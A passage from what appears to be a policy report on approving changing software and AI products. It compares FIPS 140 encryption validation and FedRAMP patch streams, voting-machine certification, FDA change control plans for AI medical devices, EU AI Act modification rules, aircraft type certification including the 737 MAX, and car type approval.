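| US export controls of 12 June 2026 | Two products, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | The Commerce Department | After release |
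| China's register | Individual services that meet numerical thresholds for behaviour | The company tests first, then the regulator | Before launch |
| House and Senate chatbot lists | Individual products, sometimes a particular version | Each chamber's own technology staff | Before staff may use them |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Behaviour, without figures | Usually the maker; an outside body for some systems | Before sale, with official checks afterwards |
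| EU AI Act, most powerful general-purpose models | The developer's management of risk | The developer, with the Commission supervising | Throughout the model's life |
| US terms for "unbiased" models | Behaviour, without figures | The agency that buys the model, mostly from the vendor's documents | At purchase and during the contract |
| California's companion-chatbot law | Behaviour, partly with figures, and a safety procedure | The operator, and courts when users sue | After launch |

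## What happens to an approved list when the software must be patched?

Every security fix creates a new version of the software, and a list of exact versions won't include it at first, as with version 5 of the discharge-letter tool. Until someone adds it, users can either keep the listed version with its known flaw or install the fixed version and break the rule. Two American programmes, one for encryption software and one for voting machines, have dealt with this conflict for years.

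### How the government validates encryption software

FIPS 140 is the US government's security standard for cryptographic modules, the hardware or software that encrypts data, signs messages and generates keys. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the validation programme with Canada's cyber security centre, and more than 1,000 modules are on its active list. Federal agencies that must encrypt information may use only validated modules. According to NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program*, data encrypted any other way counts as unencrypted.

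Validation has five main steps:

1. The maker hires an independent laboratory with government accreditation.
2. The laboratory tests the module against the standard. Part of this is an automated check that each encryption algorithm gives the right output for a given input.
3. The laboratory sends its report to the programme. The module then moves from NIST's *IUT list*, which covers products still under test, to NIST's *Modules In Process List*.
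4. The laboratory pays a fee, and the programme assigns the report to a reviewer when one is free. The reviewer and the laboratory then work through any comments.
5. The programme issues a certificate, which normally lasts five years.

The certificate lists the maker, the version and the operating environments in which the laboratory tested it. NIST's certificate for the Go Cryptographic Module, which programs written in Go use, also gives a reference number for each algorithm's tests, so a buyer can look up the tests. When a certificate expires, the module goes onto a historical list. Agencies may keep using it in existing systems but may not put it into new ones.

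Much of the time is spent waiting. sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry* for one Intel module records 341 days in the review queue between June 2025 and May 2026, and for 250 of them the review had not started. One module may not be typical, but OpenSSL, a free encryption library that much internet software uses, waited longer for a certificate. It began validating its 3.1.2 module in 2022 and got the certificate in March 2025 (OpenSSL, 2025).

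OpenSSL's next module had a similar wait. Version 3.5 came out in April 2025, and by October a laboratory had finished its work on version 3.5.4 and only the programme's review remained, as OpenSSL (2025) announced. The certificate took another 13 months. During that time OpenSSL fixed two flaws inside the module, so the certificate covered version 3.5.9 instead of 3.5.4.

The wait also delays improvements. OpenSSL 3.5 introduced encryption methods that should withstand attacks by future quantum computers, and browsers already use such methods. In *When can regulated systems move to post-quantum cryptography?*, Hurst (2026) found that only 23 of 854 validation records under the current standard covered either of two main new algorithms. Most users have to keep waiting even after a certificate is issued. If a manufacturer has built OpenSSL into its product, the customer cannot swap in the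 validated module and needs a new build from the manufacturer.

### Why a patched module loses its validated status

A certificate covers only the code that the laboratory tested. When the maker fixes a flaw, the new version is therefore unvalidated until it goes through the process itself, even though the flawed version stays validated. This is a reasonable precaution in cryptography, where a small programming mistake can make the encryption worthless.

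But NIST's *FIPS Validation and Updates, Patches, and CVEs* (2016, updated December 2026) strongly recommends patching anyway. NIST asks makers to have a laboratory test the fixed version quickly and offers an expedited review for fixes to published flaws. Each agency must decide whether to install the patch in the meantime, because NIST has neither the information nor the authority to make that decision.

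If an agency follows NIST's advice and installs the safer software, its data counts as plaintext under NIST's own rule until the new certificate is issued.

### FedRAMP's two streams

FedRAMP, which reviews the security of cloud services for federal agencies, had to settle this conflict because its providers had to both use validated modules and fix known flaws. Its January 2025 policy distinguishes two ways of receiving software. An update stream delivers the latest patches, whether or not anyone has validated them. A validated module stream delivers only the latest validated version, even if a newer one fixes a known flaw.

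FedRAMP (2025) generally prefers the update stream. It argues that the risk from a known flaw can outweigh the assurance that validation provides, especially when the new version is a patched copy of a validated one. Many updates don't change the tested encryption code. Holding a module at its validated version can also force a provider to keep old versions of other software that depends on it, and these may have serious flaws.

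The preference comes with conditions. Each provider must declare which stream it uses by default and report the exact versions it runs. If a newer version would remove a known flaw, the provider must install it promptly where feasible, whether or not that version is validated. A provider on the update stream must also keep evidence that each new major version was submitted to the validation programme within six months of release. Providers may not describe a module as "FIPS compliant", a vague phrase that could hide the difference between a validated version and a patched one.

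A validated module with a known flaw may still be the safer choice if the provider has already blocked the attack by other means, or if the replacement is immature. FedRAMP also wants makers to put their algorithms through NIST's automated tests, which they can repeat for every release. These tests preserve some assurance when the version changes, because they check what the algorithm does and take far less time than a full validation.

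### One flaw under each stream

Anyone who waited for NIST to certify version 3.1.2 of OpenSSL's module in March 2025 got a module with a known flaw, already listed as CVE-2024-13176. The module can produce ECDSA signatures, a common kind of digital signature that a server makes with a secret key. The time it took to compute a signature varied slightly with secret numbers in the calculation, so an attacker who timed many signatures precisely might be able to work out the key.

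OpenSSL's *CVEs and the FIPS provider* lists version 3.1.8 as the first in the 3.1 series with the fix. For people who stay on 3.1.2, the workaround it lists is to avoid ECDSA signatures wherever an attacker could be running software in the same data centre.

| | Update stream | Validated module stream |
|---|---|---|
| **Version in use** | 3.1.8 | 3.1.2 |
| **The timing flaw** | Fixed | Still present, so the provider needs the workaround |
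| **Status under FIPS 140** | Not validated | Validated until March 2030 |
| **What FedRAMP expects** | An accurate record of the version in use | A reason for not updating, and a plan to contain or remove the flaw |

For a cloud service, the update stream looks clearly better. An attacker may be able to rent a computer in the same data centre as the service, and the workaround would rule out ECDSA signatures for much of the service. On an isolated machine that no outsider can reach, staying with the validated version would add little risk, and FedRAMP's exception allows this.

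OpenSSL's validated modules were also slow to include the fix. In August 2026, the certificate for 3.1.2 still covered no later version. The next validated module, 3.5.9, came in November and includes the fix. A provider that relied on OpenSSL's own certificates therefore ran the flawed version for 20 months after NIST certified it, unless it switched to an unvalidated one.

NIST can add a fixed version to an existing certificate, but the maker has to request it. NIST added OpenSSL 3.0.8, which fixed two flaws inside the module, in May 2023 (OpenSSL, 2023), and version 3.0.9, which fixed a minor flaw affecting certain processors, in January 2024 (OpenSSL, 2024). OpenSSL's support policy leaves such requests to the company's discretion, and further fixes for the 3.1 series go only to customers of its support service.

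### The retirement of FIPS 140-2

On 21 September 2026, every remaining FIPS 140-2 certificate moved to the historical list, as Ivezic explains in *FIPS 140-2 Sunset* (2026). Many modules therefore lost their active status without any change to their code. The programme had been replacing FIPS 140-2 with a newer version of the standard, FIPS 140-3, since 2020.

Many replacements were not ready. According to FedRAMP, 614 modules had a full FIPS 140-3 certificate in July, while 285 were in review and 234 were still in laboratories. The validation programme had tried to clear the backlog by issuing shorter, two-year certificates for modules that laboratories had submitted before 2024. The review queue shrank to 181 modules by 30 November, too late for providers who needed a certificate in September.

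FedRAMP let providers switch to a module with a FIPS 140-3 certificate, keep the old module and record it as an open vulnerability, or move early to a module still in the queue and record that as an open vulnerability. It said it "cannot and will not help" them choose.

A provider might therefore have to report a vulnerability even though nobody had found anything wrong with its software. NIST was more relaxed and supported buying and using historical modules for existing systems. Retiring an old standard makes sense because it stops makers from meeting outdated requirements forever, but a fixed date only works well if the programme can test the replacements in time.

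### How voting systems get certified

Voting machines had a harder version of the same problem because the certificate covered much more software. The Help America Vote Act of 2002 created the Election Assistance Commission to set standards for voting systems and certify them. Federal certification is voluntary, and makers who seek it pay an accredited laboratory to test their systems against federal guidelines. But by 2019, about 40 states required it before anyone could install a system (Perez, 2019, *Moving the Needle on Voting System Updates*).

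The commission certifies a particular version of a complete voting system, including the computers used to design ballots, the scanners that read them and the underlying operating system. In 2019, a maker that updated either Windows or its own voting software created a new version of the whole system, which then needed new testing and certification.

Election officials can check that a machine runs the certified software with a hash, a short string of characters that a program calculates from a file. Even a slight change to the file changes the hash. The laboratory prepares a trusted build, an official copy of the software made from the code it has examined, and records the hashes of its files. An official can then calculate the hashes of the installed files and compare them with the laboratory's. A match shows that the software is the certified build, but not that it is free of flaws. The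 check requires access to the files, which users of a hosted AI model do not have.

### Old software in polling places

Perez, who had 15 years in the industry, estimated that certifying an updated system took three to six months at the federal level, even at a fairly fast pace, plus another one to three months for a state. After the maker had finished writing and testing an update, certification took about half a year at best, and possibly a year. The estimate is not a systematic count, but it was consistent with the state of the machines at the time.

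Perez cites an Associated Press finding that the vast majority of the country's 10,000 election jurisdictions used Windows 7 or an older operating system to create ballots, program machines and count votes. Microsoft was due to stop free updates for Windows 7 in January 2020, just before the presidential primaries. Some jurisdictions used older systems that the maker had not updated for a decade or more.

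Certification was only one reason voting machines ran outdated software. Standard contracts let makers decide whether and when to release updates. Most voting equipment has no internet connection, so workers have to update each machine by hand, for example with a USB stick. Some machines would have been out of date even without certification. But slow approval made every update more expensive and gave makers a reason to keep selling older, already certified systems.

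### Minor changes and security updates

The commission loosened its rules three months after Perez's paper. It already distinguished modifications, which need new testing and certification, from minor ("de minimis") changes, which do not materially alter how the system works. In practice, it had used the minor-change route mainly for hardware, and it treated any change that needed laboratory testing as a modification.

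The Election Assistance Commission's *Notice of Clarification NOC 19-01* (2019) extended the minor-change route to software, citing rapidly changing cyber threats. The change must be confined to a separate part of the system and must not affect how the system counts votes or make it less accurate or secure. The laboratory should be able to review the change in under about 100 hours, and it must supply new hashes, a trusted build and a list of versions for the changed software. Nobody may install the change until the commission approves it in writing.

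This is a sensible compromise, since a fix to a report's formatting doesn't need the same scrutiny as a change to the vote count. But it is limited, because a serious security flaw may be in the counting software or affect the whole system, and the urgent fix is then a modification.

A second reform, the Election Assistance Commission's *VVSG Lifecycle Policy* (2023), dealt with systems that the commission had certified under an older edition of its guidelines. It requires makers to eventually submit new systems under the latest edition, but still lets them submit certain changes to older systems. These include security patches, bug fixes, replacements for discontinued parts and changes that a new law requires. Staff decide within five business days whether a change qualifies, but the maker must still get a qualifying patch approved.

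Older voting systems also keep their certificates when new guidelines arrive, unless the commissioners vote to remove them, and election offices may continue to buy these systems. This avoids the sudden loss of status that happened to encryption modules in September 2026, but it lets older designs remain on sale for longer. A maker can apply one approved change to several certified versions at once, according to the Election Assistance Commission's *Changes to Certified Systems* (2025).

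### When naming a version works

Both lists were useful to buyers. A purchasing officer who knows nothing about cryptography can check whether a module has a certificate, which means an independent laboratory has confirmed that its algorithms work correctly. Exact version numbers also help when somebody finds a flaw. A provider that had recorded its use of OpenSSL 3.1.2 could tell immediately that the ECDSA problem affected it. But a certified module can still have flaws, and later releases in the 3.1 series fixed at least three in the module that NIST had validated.

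Approving a named version works best when the named part is small and rarely changes. OpenSSL's list of security flaws since version 3.0.0 has 87 entries, of which nine affect the encryption module in at least one version and one more might. Users can fix nearly all the others by updating the rest of the library without changing the validated module. The voting certificates covered the operating system as well, so even a routine Windows patch changed the certified product. A list of AI products would have the same problem if each entry covered the model, the system prompt and all the surrounding software.

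The rule must also specify what users should do after a flaw is discovered and before the fix is approved. FedRAMP's answer, to patch first and validate afterwards, is better than leaving each agency with two duties it cannot meet at once. Its six-month deadline stops makers from using a patch to avoid testing altogether, but it covers only major versions, so small patches could go unvalidated for much longer.

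If a product needs a security fix every month and approval takes a year, the approved version will almost always be out of date. Regulators can shorten the wait by reviewing small changes faster, as the election commission does, or by approving some kinds of change in advance, as medical regulators now do. Neither method helps if the maker never submits the fix, so a buyer who depends on the list should have a contract that requires the maker to submit it.

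## How do medical regulators approve AI that will change?

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evaluates a medical device at one point and expects it to stay largely the same afterwards, but makers of AI devices expect to keep improving theirs. The encryption programme had the same conflict and mostly left users to deal with it. The FDA instead lets a maker submit some future changes for approval with the device, and then make them without seeking approval again.

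### The FDA's list of AI devices

The FDA publishes a list of AI-enabled medical devices it has authorised for sale. The list had 1,614 entries after its update of 4 September 2026, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026).

The FDA's list, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, does not determine which products are legal. Each entry points to a separate authorisation of one device for a stated use. The FDA finds the entries mainly by searching its published summaries for AI-related terms, and it says the list is not comprehensive, so a device missing from it may still be lawfully on sale.

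The FDA authorised nearly all the devices because they resembled earlier ones. In *FDA's Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies*, Lenz (2025) counted 1,247 entries in July 2025, 96 per cent of them authorised through the 510(k) route. This route requires the maker to show that its device is "substantially equivalent" in intended use, technology and test results to one already legally on the market. Another 3 per cent used the De Novo route, for new kinds of device with low or moderate risk. Only 1 per cent went through full premarket approval, which requires clinical evidence and is the closest of the three to drug approval.

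The earlier device need not contain any AI. Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, traced the 510(k) clearances of 2024 to 141 earlier devices, 50 of which contained no AI. The standard a new AI device must meet therefore depends partly on which earlier device its maker chooses for comparison.

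### What a change plan contains

A maker that significantly changes an authorised device generally has to go back to the FDA. For a 510(k) device, that can mean a new 510(k) submission, and the median wait for AI devices on that route in 2024 was 151 days. That is short compared with the usual wait for encryption modules, but long for software that its maker might want to retrain several times a year.

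The FDA proposed the predetermined change control plan (PCCP) in 2019 to get round this. It approved the first plans as early as 2020, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Congress wrote PCCPs into law in 2022, and the FDA issued final guidance for AI devices in December 2024 and again in August 2025.

*Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation* sets out the three main parts of a plan. They are easiest to see with the imaginary discharge-letter tool, supposing that the FDA regulated it as a device.

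The first part, a description of the modifications, lists the specific changes the maker expects to make, such as retraining the model on letters from ten more hospitals. "Improve the model" would be too vague for anyone to tell whether a later change fell within the plan.

The second is the modification protocol, which covers how the maker will develop and test each change, including the results a new version must achieve (the acceptance criteria). The maker of the letter tool might promise to test every new version on 5,000 letters not used for training, and to release it only if it omits a prescribed drug from no more than 1 in 1,000 of them.

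The third part is an impact assessment, in which the maker weighs the benefits and risks of the changes. For example, retraining on other hospitals' letters might make the tool better at handling rare drugs but worse at reading doctors' local abbreviations. The maker would then have a reason to test the tool on each hospital's letters separately.

According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), a plan also includes labelling or notification requirements so that users learn about a change. If a new version passes the plan's test, the maker can release it without a new submission, so in effect the FDA approves the test in advance and the maker certifies the result.

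The permission does not cover a device that learns on its own, new intended uses or "unrestricted model replacement", as *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* points out.

### Fibresolve, a device updated under a plan

In 2024, the FDA authorised Fibresolve with a change plan attached. The program helps doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs with no known cause. More than 200 other lung diseases can resemble it, and when a scan is inconclusive, the patient may need a risky surgical biopsy.

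Version 1 used only a CT scan of the chest. Version 2 combines version 1's model with a second one, which also takes the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity, a measure of how much air the lungs can push out. If the lung measurement is missing, the program uses version 1 instead.

*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) tested both versions on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease. Under the plan, version 2 had to meet the same minimums as version 1 for sensitivity (the share of patients with the disease that the program detects) and specificity (the share of patients without it that the program correctly rules out). Testing also had to show that version 2 was "non-inferior", meaning no more than 10 percentage points worse than version 1 on either measure.

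| | Minimum required | Version 1 | Version 2 | Difference in points (95 per cent confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Above 30 per cent | 41.0 per cent | 44.6 per cent | +3.6 (−1.2 to +9.1) |
| Specificity | Above 80 per cent | 86.6 per cent | 88.0 per cent | +1.4 (−0.5 to +3.7) |

Version 2 passed easily, since even the low ends of the two intervals are far above −10. But both intervals include zero, so the study doesn't show that version 2 is better. It gave three more correct answers among the 83 patients with the disease and three more among the 217 without it. In patients whose lungs still worked fairly well, both versions detected only 11.8 per cent of cases.

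The plan worked as intended. The maker added a new type of model and three new inputs without a new submission, and anyone can compare the results with criteria the maker had set in advance. This was a much bigger change than the security patches that caused an encryption module to lose its validated status.

The criteria were loose, though. With a large enough sample, a version that found 32 of every 100 patients with the disease instead of 41 could have passed. A tighter margin would have needed more patients, because each of the 83 patients with the disease accounts for 1.2 percentage points of sensitivity. At least one author is affiliated with the maker, IMVARIA, which keeps the full design secret. The patfients' records were collected between 2005 and 2018. A maker that tests version after version on the same patients may gradually learn which changes happen to score well on them.

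A device could also get worse gradually. If each version could be 10 points worse than the one before, three updates could make the device 30 points worse without any of them failing its test. Fibresolve's maker compared version 2 with the version that the FDA had authorised, and a plan should require versions 3 and 4 to be compared with that authorised version too.

Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues (2026), in *AEGIS*, built a prototype that works this way and tried it on a model for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. One updated version had a sensitivity of 70.2 per cent, above the minimum of 66 per cent. But this was 2.1 points below the original model, and the system allowed a drop of only 1.5 points, so it sent the update to clinicians for review. The thresholds were illustrative, but combining a fixed minimum with a fixed comparison to the original model seems a good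 approach for real plans.

### Few devices have a plan

Dabek and colleagues found that only 43 (5.4 per cent) of the 794 AI devices the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025 had an authorised change plan (reported in Eglovitch, 2026, *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*). They also checked how many of the plans reported each of four elements.

| Element | Share of plans that reported it |
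|---|---|
| List of modifications | 90 per cent |
| Modification protocol | 83 per cent |
| Plan for notifying users | 74 per cent |
| Impact assessment | 72 per cent |
| All four | 72 per cent |

Among makers that had a plan for notifying users, 70 per cent did so by changing the label or instructions, and only 30 per cent wrote to users directly. A doctor who doesn't reread the instructions might not notice that the device has changed.

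Almarie and colleagues found a much higher share for 2024 alone, with 28 plans among 168 devices, or 17 per cent. Part of the gap comes from their lower count of devices. They used the FDA's list in May 2025, which the agency had last updated in September 2024, so they probably missed devices from late 2024. After the July update, Lenz counted 253 devices for 2024. Even if none of the missing devices had a plan, the share would still be 11 per cent.

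The numbers of plans are harder to reconcile, probably because the two teams counted differently. Almarie's team read the FDA's decision summaries by hand and recorded whether a plan appeared in them, while Dabek's worked from FDA databases and counted authorised plans. If both counts are right, the FDA authorised only 15 plans in 2023 and 2025 combined, although 2025 was the busiest year for new devices and the first after the final guidance. Dabek's team seems to have covered nearly every device, since the yearly totals in The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* add up to 795 for the same three years. On either count, more than four in five devices had no plan.

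Nobody has established why. Dabek's team found that makers with different levels of experience could get a plan authorised, and concluded that there must be "unidentified barriers". Almarie and colleagues suggest that makers are unsure what the FDA expects, and that the rules were still new. Both explanations are plausible, and the newness of the rules should matter less over time.

Some makers may also find it easier to submit each change for review than to write a plan. A maker that updates its device once every two years can probably tolerate a five-month review, and 20 of the clearances in 2024 used the Special 510(k), a shorter route for changes to a maker's own device. A maker that writes a plan has to know years ahead what it will want to change, and competitors can read whatever the FDA publishes about the plan. Plans are most useful to firms that update often and in predictable ways,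 and there may not be many of those yet.

### Does authorisation show that a device is safe?

Authorisation shows that FDA staff have reviewed a device's safety and effectiveness for its intended use. It is much weaker evidence that patients do better when doctors use the device. TechTarget's *Less than 1% of FDA-cleared AI devices tested for clinical benefits* (2026) covers a study that found evaluations of patient benefit for only three of more than 1,300 devices. An accurate device can still fail to help patients, for example if doctors ignore it or would have reached the same diagnosis anyway.

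Basic accuracy figures are often missing too. Only 49 of the 168 devices that Almarie and colleagues examined had both sensitivity and specificity in their public summaries, and only 26 had the patients' race or ethnicity. The makers may still have done the tests, because the FDA leaves most of an application out of the summary. But hospitals often can't compare two authorised devices from public documents.

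Problems after release are also hard to see. Babic and colleagues, whose work Afdideh and colleagues cite, studied 943 adverse event reports involving 823 AI devices between 2010 and 2023, and judged the reporting system insufficient for assessing their safety. The system collects individual incidents, but there may be no single incident to report if a program's accuracy slips from 90 to 80 per cent after a hospital buys new scanners. A low number of reports or recalls is therefore weak evidence of safety, because somebody has to notice a fault before it can lead to either.

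Automatic monitoring can fill some of this gap. The AEGIS prototype compared new patients' data with data from the hospital where the developers had set it up. With batches of 500 patients or more, it recognised every batch from a different hospital and raised no false alarms. It detects only that the patients have changed, so somebody still has to check whether the model has become less accurate.

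A change plan can't make up for weak evidence about the original device. If regulators never required evidence that the original helps patients, a new version can be non-inferior to it and still not help them.

### The EU's rule on substantial modification

Under Article 43(4) of the EU AI Act, a high-risk system needs a new assessment after a substantial modification. This is a change that the maker did not plan for in the first assessment and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. For systems that keep learning after release, the article exempts changes that the maker determined in advance and described in the technical documentation.

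The EU's approach rests on the same idea as the American plan, but much less of the detail has been worked out. According to Afdideh and colleagues, no EU instrument yet creates an equivalent of the change plan, and it remains unclear which modifications count as substantial.

Version 2 of Fibresolve has the same purpose as version 1, so under the EU's definition an unplanned update like it would need a new assessment only if it affected compliance. Since the Act sets no figure for accuracy, two assessors could reasonably disagree about whether a 3-point fall in sensitivity affects compliance. Fibresolve's American plan avoids this disagreement by setting a 10-point margin, though a generous one.

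Medical AI in Europe also has to satisfy the Medical Devices Regulation, which has its own assessment. The two assessments may partly merge. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* (Khan and Saeed, 2026) explains that a 2026 amendment lets the Commission limit some of the AI Act's requirements where a product's own safety law already gives equivalent protection. Since the AI Act's duties for medical devices don't start until August 2028, nobody knows yet how strictly assessors will read Article 43(4).

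### Can a change plan cover a general-purpose model?

Fibresolve does one job, and its maker controls the model. A growing number of companies want to build medical products on general-purpose language models, which can do thousands of jobs and usually belong to somebody else.

The FDA has almost no experience with devices that use generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. In September 2026 a government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the agency had authorised more than 1,500 devices with AI in them, but none that used generative AI. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) disputes this, citing UpDoc, which the FDA cleared in December 2025. UpDoc uses a language model to talk to the patient, with a fixed protocol underneath. The disagreement may be about whether such a limited use counts as generative AI.

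In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which sets no policy. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes three sources of change that worry the agency. The device maker may update its software, the model may keep evolving in use, or the outside company that supplies the model may alter it. The FDA's options range from having the maker note a change in its own quality records to requiring full authorisation beforehand, with change plans as one possibility in between.

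Each part of a change plan is harder to write when the product relies on a supplier's AI model. The maker cannot describe the modifications, because the supplier decides what the next model will be and may not tell anyone. Khan and Saeed note that European law requires the supplier to give the maker the information it needs, but that the maker may have no practical way to force a foreign supplier to comply.

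The protocol is also difficult. The FDA acknowledges that the range of possible questions and answers may be too large to test. It proposes to copy the way doctors qualify, by testing a sample of important skills, such as recognising an emergency or calculating a dose, and then checking the product in realistic use. After a change, the maker could repeat the tests. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, objects that the FDA has skipped the earlier question of how a maker should set pass marks for a product whose answers vary.

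These problems look manageable if the plan covers a narrow product instead of the underlying model. Covington reports that the FDA already takes this view, since it wants makers to evaluate the finished device. The maker of the discharge-letter tool doesn't need to know what a supplier will change in its next model, because a missing drug is an error whichever model wrote the letter. The maker could define the modification as "the supplier releases a new model", run the new model on its 5,000 test letters and keep the old one in use until the new one passes.

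The device maker must be able to stay on the old model while it tests the new one, and it must find out about every change. Innolitics advises device makers to negotiate both conditions with their suppliers. The FDA is also considering a confidential file in which a supplier could describe its model and promise to give notice of updates, but the file would be voluntary, and the agency sees limited incentive for suppliers to disclose much. Even if both conditions are met, current plans may not cover a supplier's future models. Fibresolve's maker specified its new model in advance, whereas permission to adopt whatever a supplier releases next comes close to the unrestricted replacement that a plan does not allow.

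The FDA may also accept more uncertainty before release in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz doubts it will, because the agency has offered that bargain before and, in her experience, has been reluctant to follow through. Reuter (2026) reports in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that the discussion paper had drawn hundreds of comments by the autumn. Covington thinks formal policy could be months or years away.

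A complete change plan doesn't seem possible for the general-purpose model itself. Its developer could promise that each new version will pass certain tests, such as one showing that it gives no more help with making a weapon than the last version did. That promise would be useful, but it would cover only the dangers tested for. A new version could pass all of the tests and still be worse at drafting discharge letters, because the developer had no reason to test for that.

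## What do aircraft and cars show about approving types of machine?

Aviation regulators had to decide how much an approved design may change long before the FDA did. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies the design (with a type certificate) and its manufacture. It also certifies each finished aircraft, because a factory can build a good design badly. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a Boeing 737 in flight because workers had left out the four bolts that should have held it. AI makers have less of this problem because software can be copied exactly.

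### How a certified aircraft may change

An aircraft's maker and the FAA first agree on which safety standards the design must meet and how the maker will show that it meets them. Many of the standards are performance requirements. For example, a failure that could destroy the aircraft must be extremely improbable, however the maker achieves that. The maker then supplies evidence from calculations and test flights. The FAA authorises some of the maker's employees to do much of the checking, because it doesn't have enough engineers to do it all.

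How much review a later change needs depends on its size. A minor change has no appreciable effect on things like weight, strength, reliability or handling, and needs little review. A major change needs its own approval, often as an amendment to the existing certificate. The maker needs a new certificate only if the change is so extensive that the FAA would have to re-examine almost the whole aircraft.

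A significantly changed aircraft must generally meet current standards, but the maker may use older ones for parts the change doesn't affect, or where the newer standard would add little safety or be impractical. This avoids a lot of unnecessary work on parts that have flown safely for decades. It also gives makers a reason to present a new aircraft as a version of an old one. The Boeing 737 received its type certificate in 1967, and in March 2017 the FAA amended that certificate to cover the 737 MAX.

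### The 737 MAX

The MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and were mounted further forward and higher. In some manoeuvres they made the nose rise too easily, so Boeing added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail.

At first, MCAS acted only in fast, tight turns. It required both a steep angle between the wing and the oncoming air and a strong g-force, and it could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. In 2016, after test flights, Boeing extended it to low speeds. Boeing removed the g-force requirement, because g-forces are weaker at low speeds, and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. MCAS now relied on a single angle sensor and could act repeatedly if that sensor gave a false reading.

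This happened on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and on an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. The pilots couldn't overcome the repeated nose-down commands, and 346 people died in the two crashes. Regulators around the world grounded the MAX, and the FAA did not let it fly again until November 2020. In the redesigned version, MCAS compares two sensors, acts only once each time the angle rises and never moves the stabiliser further than the pilots can counteract.

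The Joint Authorities Technical Review (2019), an inquiry by aviation regulators from several countries, found that Boeing's certification documents never evaluated MCAS as a complete function. The information was spread over several documents, and Boeing had not updated all of them after it strengthened the system. Boeing had also assumed that pilots would recognise and correct a malfunction within seconds. The Lion Air crew had probably never heard of MCAS, because the FAA had let Boeing leave it out of the manual. Boeing later admitted, in a settlement with the Justice Department, that two of its pilots had misled the FAA's training group about the low-speed version of MCAS.

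Boeing had strong commercial reasons to present the change as small. According to the final report of the House transportation committee (2020), the company had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the MAX required simulator training. Notes from a 2013 meeting record a warning that calling MCAS a new function might mean more certification and training work, and a suggestion to treat it as part of an older system.

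This failure involved a performance requirement as well as product approval. MCAS, as Boeing built it, was very hard to reconcile with the requirement on catastrophic failures. The FAA missed this because it was reviewing the differences from an earlier aircraft, relied on Boeing to describe them, and had an out-of-date description of the most dangerous one. An AI regulator that reviews only the changes developers report would have the same weakness.

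### What the 2020 reform altered

Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Makers must now tell the FAA about any system that can alter an airliner's flight path without a pilot's command, and they face penalties for hiding one. The FAA must check assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates the related safety findings to the maker. It must also approve the individual employees who act on its behalf.

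The Act required the FAA to revise its rule on changed designs so that reviewers consider the effect of a change on the whole aircraft. It also required makers to run a safety management system, a set of procedures for finding hazards, controlling them and learning from incidents. This added management-based regulation to type certification, while amended certificates and delegation remained in place.

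One part of the Act showed how hard it is to hold a maker to a newer standard. It barred the FAA from certifying any airliner after December 2022 without a modern system for alerting the crew to faults. Two further versions of the MAX missed the deadline, and Congress exempted them on condition that Boeing added other safety features. Airlines had ordered hundreds of these aircraft and wanted pilots to switch easily between versions, so refusing the exemption would have been expensive.

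### Machine learning in European aircraft

Traditional aviation software starts from written requirements, and engineers trace each piece of code back to one of them. Nobody can do that for a trained neural network, because its behaviour comes from data. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has proposed "learning assurance" as a substitute. Under its 2024 concept paper, the maker first defines the conditions in which the model will work, such as weather, altitude and runway type. It then has to show that the training data cover those conditions, test the model on data not used in training, and check that the version installed on the aircraft behaves like the trained one.

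The concept paper covers models that assist a human or work with one, and leaves more autonomous systems for later. It also leaves out models that keep learning in service. The maker trains the model, freezes it and submits the frozen version. Flight data can help improve a later model, but that model counts as a change to the design. EASA's first formal proposal on the subject, in November 2025, built on this guidance.

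Freezing the model ensures that the system in use is the one that was approved, which is hard to guarantee with a hosted chatbot. It is practical for airlines because the software is on board the aircraft. Freezing also slows improvement, which seems acceptable for a system that helps to land an aircraft, but less so for a tool that has to recognise new kinds of cyberattack every week.

### Does approval make cars safer than self-certification?

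Aircraft makers need a regulator's approval in every large market, but car makers need it only in some. In Europe, a car maker submits a new model to a national authority, which has a sample tested and issues an approval that is valid across the EU. The maker then certifies that each car it builds matches the approved type. This system incorporates many technical regulations that countries have agreed at the United Nations (European Commission, 2025).

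American carmakers certify their own cars against federal standards, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) tests some of them afterwards. It can order a recall if a model fails a standard or if a defect creates an unreasonable risk, even in a model that meets every standard. Defect recalls can address behaviour that nobody thought to write a test for, but only after the cars are on the road.

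Americans die on the roads at more than twice the European rate per head. We can learn almost nothing about approval from that comparison, since Americans also drive further, in larger vehicles and on different roads. In *Comparing motor-vehicle crash risk of EU and US vehicles*, Flannagan, Bálint and colleagues (2018) used a better method. They used detailed data on individual crashes to model the risk of serious injury, with one model for cars built to EU standards and another for cars built to US standards, and applied both models to the same crashes.

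| Type of crash (American crash population) | Estimated risk of serious injury or death, European cars | Estimated risk, American cars |
|---|---|---|
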